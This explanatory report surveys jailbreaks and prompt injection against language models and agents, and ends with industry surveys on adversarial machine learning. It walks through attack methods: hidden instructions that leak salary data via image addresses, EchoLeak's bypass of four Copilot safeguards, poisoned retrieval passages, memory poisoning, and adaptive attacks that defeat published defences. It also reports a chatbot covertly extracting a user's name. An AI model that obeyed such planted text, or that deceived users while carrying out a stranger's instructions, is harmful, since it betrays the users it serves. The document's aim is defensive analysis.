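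Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Making a chemical or biological weapon involves many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer is much less useful than a method that reliably produces detailed ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version was more practical. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. However, the version shown to withstand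 thousands of hours of human attack was not the one shown to refuse few harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same system. Attackers had beaten the older classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the chatbot answer in disguised language. The new classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes a disguise easier to recognise. To save computing, a simple formula first screens every conversation using numbers the chatbot has already calculated, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that uses more computing.

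The table compares four versions. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost relative to the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
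| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are large, but how the systems rank on security is less certain. If the attempts were independent, even the old system would have had about a one-in-nine chance of allowing at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The testers' questions and rewards also weren't the same in every round. At the final system's refusal rate, the classifiers would block 5,000 of every ten million requests, some of them real attacks.

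Experts outside the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version that first ran a classifier that uses little compute, though it took automated tools and considerable effort. The paid testers had found none. No one found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but one may still exist, since the paid testers missed the earlier one.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model did little better than chance under the first attack. The large difference between the two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

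### Minutes for one model, hours for another

Developers have an interest in reporting that their safeguards work, so outside tests are useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards, so some attacks avoid the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

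The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. For one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for forbidden biology questions. For another, released six months later, it took over seven hours and a new method. This does not show that newer systems are generally harder to break, since the institute also found recent ones that were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. A model's ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into defences.

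How hard it is to get a chatbot to break its rules also depends on the subject. Biological weapons are among the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found it easier to break the rules on other forbidden ones. A subject with few legitimate uses is simpler to block. Computer security is harder to block because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who want to break into them.

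In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had selected, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 documentation, as summarised by the security company Penligent, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. OpenAI said it had dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

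Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Users of open models don't need a clever prompt, because anyone with the parameters can cheaply remove the trained refusals and run the model without the classifiers. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

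### What is the forbidden answer worth?

Jailbreaks need little access and often little money, and they work on deployed systems. So how dangerous they are depends mostly on what the answers allow someone to do. Wei and colleagues' main example was a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which is widely known information. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic and didn't check whether it was correct, although many answers seemed accurate to them.

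Other measures were cruder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which came out at the end of the comment window, counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked certain phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This method counts meaningless text as a success and misses detailed criminal advice that contains the word "illegal".

The harmful output in these papers was often only embarrassing. Carlini and colleagues got an image-reading system to insult a user's neighbour and give advice on getting away with murder, but they thought the advice rather poor and called the harms they had shown "fairly benign". Zou and colleagues thought publishing their method would add little harm for the time being, since many handmade jailbreaks were already circulating. They expected the risk to grow as people adopted language models more widely and let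 them act on their own.

A reasonable argument for not worrying much about jailbreaks in 2023 was that they can't extract knowledge a model doesn't have. If the model knows only what a search engine would find, a jailbreak saves a criminal some time. If the model also makes mistakes that the criminal can't recognise, using it may even get in the way. But this argument depended on the limited abilities of the models of the time, which developers were working to improve.

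The UK institute's tests show how much weaker the argument has become. Models first outscored biologists with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher. In another study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced models as for those who had only the internet (the confidence interval, presumably 95%, ran from 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. In the institute's internal studies, novices with a language model also succeeded at difficult practical laboratory tasks.

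Somebody with a feasible plan for a weapon still has to obtain the materials, do the work and avoid being caught. The institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. It also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak. But a novice may be able to copy a published one, at least until the developer blocks it.

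By April 2023, a public website was collecting jailbreaks and letting visitors vote for the best. Wei and colleagues tested four from the site, one of which worked on 75% of their requests to GPT-4. The votes show that jailbreaks were popular, but most users may have wanted only to amuse themselves or get around an annoying refusal. Neither the laboratory papers nor the institute's tests measured whether anyone used the answers to commit a crime, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how many people jailbreaks have harmed. Criminals who get useful help from a chatbot also have no reason to report it.

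Developers can make the search for a jailbreak riskier by banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found about one serious jailbreak per 53,000 attempts when they tested the old system, and few criminals could send that many suspicious requests unnoticed. But they could experiment on an open model or choose a commercial one with weaker safeguards, provided it could supply the information they needed.

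The UK AI Security Institute therefore sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. Capabilities that only the most advanced models have today become cheaper to reproduce, and eventually somebody offers them without safeguards. Until then, governments can prepare for the misuse and defenders can use the same capabilities. This period may be short, since the institute cites outside estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

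## How can a web page or an email take over an AI assistant?

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the user's assistant reads them during an ordinary task and carries them out. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the chatbot's rules. The attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant's provider, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it.

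### Instructions and data in one stream

When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's emails, the language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts priority over others. But this priority is only a learned tendency, like a chatbot's refusals, so the model may treat a sentence in an email as a request instead of information.

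Databases have a similar weakness if a customer can type a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command separately from the customer's text, or by rejecting text that isn't in the expected format. A language model has no separate channel for data, and as Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025), natural language has no fixed format to check.

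In this invented case, one of the employee's emails comes from a stranger. Below a routine paragraph about a delivery, the stranger has written instructions to the assistant in white letters on a white background. They say to find the latest salary file and put its contents into the web address of a picture on the stranger's server. The assistant opens the file, which the employee has permission to read, and includes the picture in its summary. When the employee's computer tries to load the picture, it sends the salaries to the stranger's server as part of the address. The employee sees a normal summary and perhaps a broken image.

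The leak depends on three conditions:

- The assistant can read private data, in this case the salary file.
- It also reads untrusted content, which means text that an outsider can write.
- It has a way to send data out, in this case the address of the picture.

If any one of these is missing, the salaries don't reach the stranger. But an assistant that can't send anything may still do harm, for example by deleting the file or leaving a warning from the bank out of the summary.

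### The first demonstrations

People already knew that users could override a chatbot's instructions by typing certain text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when the text comes from someone other than the user. The paper appeared in February 2023, the month before NIST's call for comments, as companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. A later version included tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March.

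They attacked three kinds of system:

- They built their own applications on OpenAI's models, which could search the web, open pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. All of these tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content.
- Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, was a real product running on GPT-4. It could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, so the researchers hid instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computers.
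- GitHub Copilot, also a real product, suggests code to programmers and takes some of its context from other files.

In one test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist who had asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about the journalist's plans, then about work and pen names, and finally offered a link to an exclusive online community with a code made from the journalist's name. Following the link would have sent the name to the attacker. None of these tactics were in the hidden text. In other tests, hidden text made Bing Chat promise an Amazon gift card to users who verified their account, and summarize search results incorrectly.

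The mock applications showed what might happen once assistants could do more. An email assistant read a malicious message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the message could spread like a computer worm. Another assistant saved part of the attack in its notes, and the attack took effect again when the assistant read them in a new session. The researchers kept the effect harmless by making the assistant talk like a pirate. Copilot was harder to attack because the injection was much less effective in large programs.

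Greshake and colleagues showed through examples that these attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they succeeded. The attacks took little effort and required no calculation. Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page.

### False documents

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false passages in such collections. One example passage was meant to make the model answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI.

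The program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then retrieves the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A planted passage must therefore resemble the question enough for the program to retrieve it, and must also lead the model to give the false answer. These aims can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by writing each passage in two parts, one for each aim.

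Researchers added five passages per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the model gave the attacker's false answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The five passages for one question were about 0.0002% of the collection. The attacker could not read the collection or send queries to the retrieval program or the model. A large collection gives little protection, because a planted passage only has to rank above others on the same subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a version that needs only one planted text per question.

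This attack is simpler than poisoning a model before training, because a planted passage can work as soon as the program has indexed it. A detector that looks for hidden instructions will also miss the passage, because it contains none. But the owner can undo the damage by deleting the passage, and the attacker has to choose the questions in advance and get text into the collection. Adding text is easy on a site that accepts comments and much harder in a company's private files. If chatbots cited the pro-Russian Pravda sites because they had looked them up, those answers suffered from the same weakness.

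### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot helps employees search and summarise their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to make it leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack, which Aim Security called EchoLeak, got past four safeguards:

1. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections. The attackers worded the email as if it were an ordinary request to the employee, so the classifier missed it.
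2. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not a less common one.
3. A link leaks data only if somebody clicks on it. The attackers used a picture instead, which the employee's program tried to load automatically.
4. A browser rule allowed pictures only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites on request, so it passed the data on to the attackers' server.

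The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no hint that the email was involved. Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it the following month as CVE-2025-32711. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. That word suggests a crime, but the only people known to have used the attack were the researchers who reported it. The attack is still strong evidence of a threat because it worked on a widely used product and needed only the victim's email address. Microsoft could close each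 gap, but Copilot still had to read emails from strangers.

### Competitions against agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by editing files, running commands or making payments. An injection can do more when the agent has more tools. In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to expose confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through indirect injections, compared with 7.8% through requests typed directly by the user.

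Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition with 464 participants and a harder task. Participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user an answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

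The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked on Opus 4.5. One kind of text presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

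Participants could see the conversation before they wrote the injection and knew which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for attacks that have to work in a single turn. They also warn against using the figures to measure security in practice, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack.

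Participants attacked Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times. Only 0.5% of those attacks succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition.

### The effect of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) in a hundred.

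Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of strong attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which also ran the two competitions. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
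|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

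Many attackers also don't care who the victim is. If a criminal emails 100,000 people whose assistants will read the message, and the injection works 1% of the time, the criminal can expect 1,000 victims on average. But if all the assistants use the same model and settings, the email may work on a large share of them or on almost none, and the developer may be able to stop it everywhere with one update.

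### Who is planting instructions?

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published evidence of hidden instructions on real websites, summarised in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Some of the hidden instructions it found were jokes, such as telling an assistant to tweet like a bird. Others were meant to manipulate search results, steal access keys or delete all the files on the user's computer. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the starting number, this increase doesn't show how large the problem is.

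Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Another page was written to direct payments to a donation link. The same templates appeared on several websites, which suggests that people were sharing tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The pages show that somebody is trying to attack agents for profit, but not that any agent paid. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

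Some people who use injections are not criminals in the usual sense. Some researchers, for example, have put hidden requests for a favourable review in their manuscripts, in case a reviewer gives the text to a chatbot.

Most of the attacks known to have worked in 2026 are still researchers' demonstrations. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that within ten days in July, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. One method was to poison an agent's memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how Forcepoint demonstrated this on a travel assistant. The assistant visited a page that looked like official booking advice and stored its hidden text as a trusted fact. When the user later asked for travel advice, it recommended a fake company. Greshake and colleagues had shown the same weakness in 2023 with the pirate demonstration, but by 2026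 real assistants had long-term memory.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who knows them

Defences against evasion had often failed against attacks designed for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that language model researchers were repeating the mistake of not testing against such attacks. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but usually against a fixed list of old attacks or an automated search not adapted to the defence.

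Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They used gradients, reinforcement learning (which trains a model to write better attacks), a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
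|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and checks for the same actions | 95% |

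The fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many successful texts presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, for example as a company rule about logging changes. A detector can't easily block such sentences, because real company documents contain similar ones. MELON failed to stop 76% of attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Attackers who knew how it worked wrote text that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's check.

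On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Detectors would probably stop many of the crude instructions that Google and Forcepoint later found on websites.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed large amounts of computing, and their search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Somebody who sends a malicious email to a stranger doesn't get that feedback, but they can often buy the same product and test emails on their own account until the injection works. *The Attacker Moves Second* also doesn't measure how much the attacks would cost a criminal, since the researchers wanted to find out whether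 the defences could be broken at all.

Later studies have mostly supported the criticism. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another team that tested eight defences against indirect injection and got past all of them. In the paper's own tests, the attacker has ten rounds to improve a deceptive pop-up window and knows the defence's rules but not its parameters.

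### Training against a stronger attacker

Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't work. They pointed out that adversarial training had helped image classifiers only when the program computed new attacks during training. OpenAI has since applied this idea to prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls highly robust to injections, though the attacker had had less practice with pictures and with attacks spread over several turns.

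*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A collection of attacks may look large because it contains the same attack many times.

The attack success rates that developers report for their own models have fallen quickly. Anthropic tested Claude as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic reported further gains against such attacks for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared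 with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the absence of successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Companies' resistance to injection is difficult to compare because they publish different amounts of test data. By mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use. OpenAI had published results for one, from tests that used known attacks, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

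In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To examine whether such low figures meant that developers had solved the problem, they built a new attacker out of 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and could try up to 320 injections per scenario.

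They also changed the attacker's goal, which was now to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker uses text in the booking confirmation to try to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to send someone's passwords away because it recognises the danger, so that refusal doesn't show that it can tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which used Gemini 4 Argon.

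| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open models, which do well at many tasks but have almost no resistance to this attack. Gemini 4 Argon did much better, resisting all 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker used one of the three weaker Gemini models. So a test with last year's attacker can make a model look safe when it isn't. Attackers also improve with practice. When the attacking agents using Argon started with no prepared strategies but could record what had worked in earlier scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 5% of scenarios, down from 34%.

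These figures probably overstate the danger to users of Google's products, because the researchers had switched off all defences outside the model. In a separate test, they left Google's defences on and used an older set of scenarios with malicious goals. A weaker attacker with 25 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the extra defences helped, but Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on training the model. Google says it uses several layers of defence to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

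### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

An owner who can't prevent every injection can still remove one of the three conditions for a leak. An assistant that reads strangers' emails could lose its access to confidential files, or a program could block pictures from outside websites. Limiting an assistant's actions also helps. According to Forcepoint, an assistant that can only summarise pages is a much less valuable target than one that can make payments. But people buy agents because they combine these abilities. Asking the user to confirm every action preserves them, but someone who has approved 50 harmless actions in a day may not read the next request carefully.

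Checks in ordinary software are more reliable than asking the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter could know what to look for because the secrets were a few items planted in the model's instructions, whereas nobody can make a complete list of the confidential sentences in a company's mailboxes.

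Some designs keep outside text from influencing the choice of actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced one called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another model reads the outside text and extracts information, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against the owner's rules.

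Suppose a user asks such an assistant to find today's invoice from a builder and pay it. The program might have four steps:

1. Find today's email from the builder.
2. Extract the amount and the account number.
3. Check that the account number matches the one in the user's contacts.
4. Pay the amount.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding anything. If the email gives the attacker's account number, the check in the third step fails. This is stricter than a sandbox, which limits an agent to certain programs or network connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent whose sandbox allows email can still send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can also check whether the recipient is allowed to receive the specific data being sent.

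The separation doesn't stop every kind of deception. A false invoice for a plausible amount could still get through, and a summary of a dishonest web page would still be misleading. CaMeL also works badly when the user wants the assistant to decide what to do after reading something, as in "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for". Somebody has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block useful work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of the Python programming language, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove where data can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

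*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed lists of attacks, as they did with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But an attacker who knows a defence's rules would look for something harmful that they allow, such as a small payment to an account that the user has already approved.

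## Which of these attacks have been used outside the laboratory?

Nearly all success rates in the research literature come from researchers' own attacks. To find out what criminals and other hostile users have done, one has to ask the people who run machine learning systems or search records of known incidents. Neither source is very good, but both cover many kinds of attack, which allows a rough comparison.

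### What organisations feared in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), which NIST's 2023 draft cited when it called poisoning the most critical vulnerability. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government or cybersecurity. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same. They went through a list of 11 attacks and asked for the one that would affect the organisation most.

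Poisoning got ten votes and model stealing six. Backdoors and model inversion got four each, membership inference three and adversarial examples two. (These add up to 29, so the count contains a small error.) Nobody chose the other five attacks, which included attacks on the supply chain and on software that a model depends on. Yet 16 of the organisations built their models with public software frameworks, and another ten bought machine learning as a service. Many security analysts assumed that libraries from companies like Google and Facebook had already been tested against such attacks.

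The organisations voted on how much an attack would hurt, so their votes don't show how likely they thought it was. Most were more worried about other things. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, so most were choosing from a list of largely unfamiliar attacks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first partly because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's offensive chatbot, which a financial technology company mentioned by name.

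### What practitioners had experienced

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used a questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen someone get around one of their AI systems. Twenty-four said they had, and the researchers asked them to describe what happened.

| What the 24 practitioners described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
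| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Even the first two rows include doubtful cases. Two of the evasion cases were self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned a dangerous path, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, users of a recruitment system sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. One of the poisoning cases was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. This attack needed no mathematics or break-in, and few papers on poisoning consider disgruntled labellers.

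Five out of 139 is 3.6%. With a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people they knew and members of online communities. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to fill it in because they knew too little, had no exposure to the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. Their absence probably made attacks look more common. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, which may have made attacks look less common.

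Some practitioners also had trouble recognising attacks. One described a malware detector that got worse after a single family of malware had flooded its training data. The cause was a badly configured filter, although it looked like poisoning. Another said that users had tested which comments set off the company's spam and abuse filters and shared the results. This is black-box evasion, but the practitioner mentioned it when asked about membership inference, and it isn't among the three cases in the table. So the survey probably missed some evasion and included some unintended errors.

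### Why fear and experience differ

In the same survey, having seen a system circumvented did not predict how relevant people thought any particular attack was, but knowing about adversarial machine learning did. People who knew more were more concerned. This could mean that experts see real dangers that others overlook, or that people who read papers about attacks come to expect them.

As a check, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack among the real ones, in which altered training data would delete the model after training. Some participants considered it highly relevant, but overall they rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, so their concern about the real attacks wasn't just a reaction to any alarming description.

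Participants who dismissed an attack usually had a practical reason. Those who didn't worry about poisoning most often said that nobody outside the organisation could reach the training data, and many participants dismissed evasion on similar grounds, saying that outsiders couldn't reach the data their models receive in use. Participants who worried about membership inference mostly feared a data breach, and those who worried about model stealing mostly feared losing intellectual property to a competitor. Any company already understands these harms. Evasion is harder to match to a familiar harm, and several participants who took it seriously still regarded it as a quality problem rather than a security problem.

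A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But of the six statistical tests run, only the result for a background in privacy would survive a standard correction for multiple tests. In line with the earlier findings, of the eight participants who had worked with neural networks, four saw security problems in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, but only one had ever used them.

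### Who could reach the models?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) instead asked what an outsider could do. They recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, during NIST's comment window, and asked whether a third party could reach their training data, send inputs to their model, see its outputs or obtain its parameters. The table shows the answers beside the results of the two earlier surveys.

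| Attack | Organisations that feared it most (2020, out of 28) | Cases practitioners described (2022, out of 139) | Systems giving outsiders the necessary access (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | 2 | 6.6% |
| Model stealing | 6 | 0 | 35.3% |
| Backdoor | 4 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Membership inference | 3 | 0 | 37.3% |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 (two doubtful) | 34.6% (black-box), 4.1% (white-box) |

Organisations were five times as likely to choose poisoning as evasion, even though outsiders could query about a third of the models and could rarely access the training data. But the 6.6% covers only direct access to the finished training set, which an attacker who plants text on the web doesn't need. Among the practitioners who kept their training data closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned someone else's models, so an attacker could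 reach them through the supplier.

The systems tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit, while only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box evasion attacks in one review needed. By these figures, an attack that takes 1,000 queries could work against about 24% of the systems, and one that takes only a handful might work against 44%. Research that reduces the number of queries therefore addresses a real obstacle for attackers, but the systems with no limit were already open to attacks that need more queries.

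The figures reflect what practitioners, mostly in Europe and North America, believed about their own systems. They also reflect the time of the survey, since the researchers didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could send inputs but couldn't see the outputs. This arrangement was unusual in 2023, and Grosse and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely studied it. An assistant that reads a stranger's email works in much the same way, because the stranger supplies the text but doesn't see the answer.

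### What the incident databases contain

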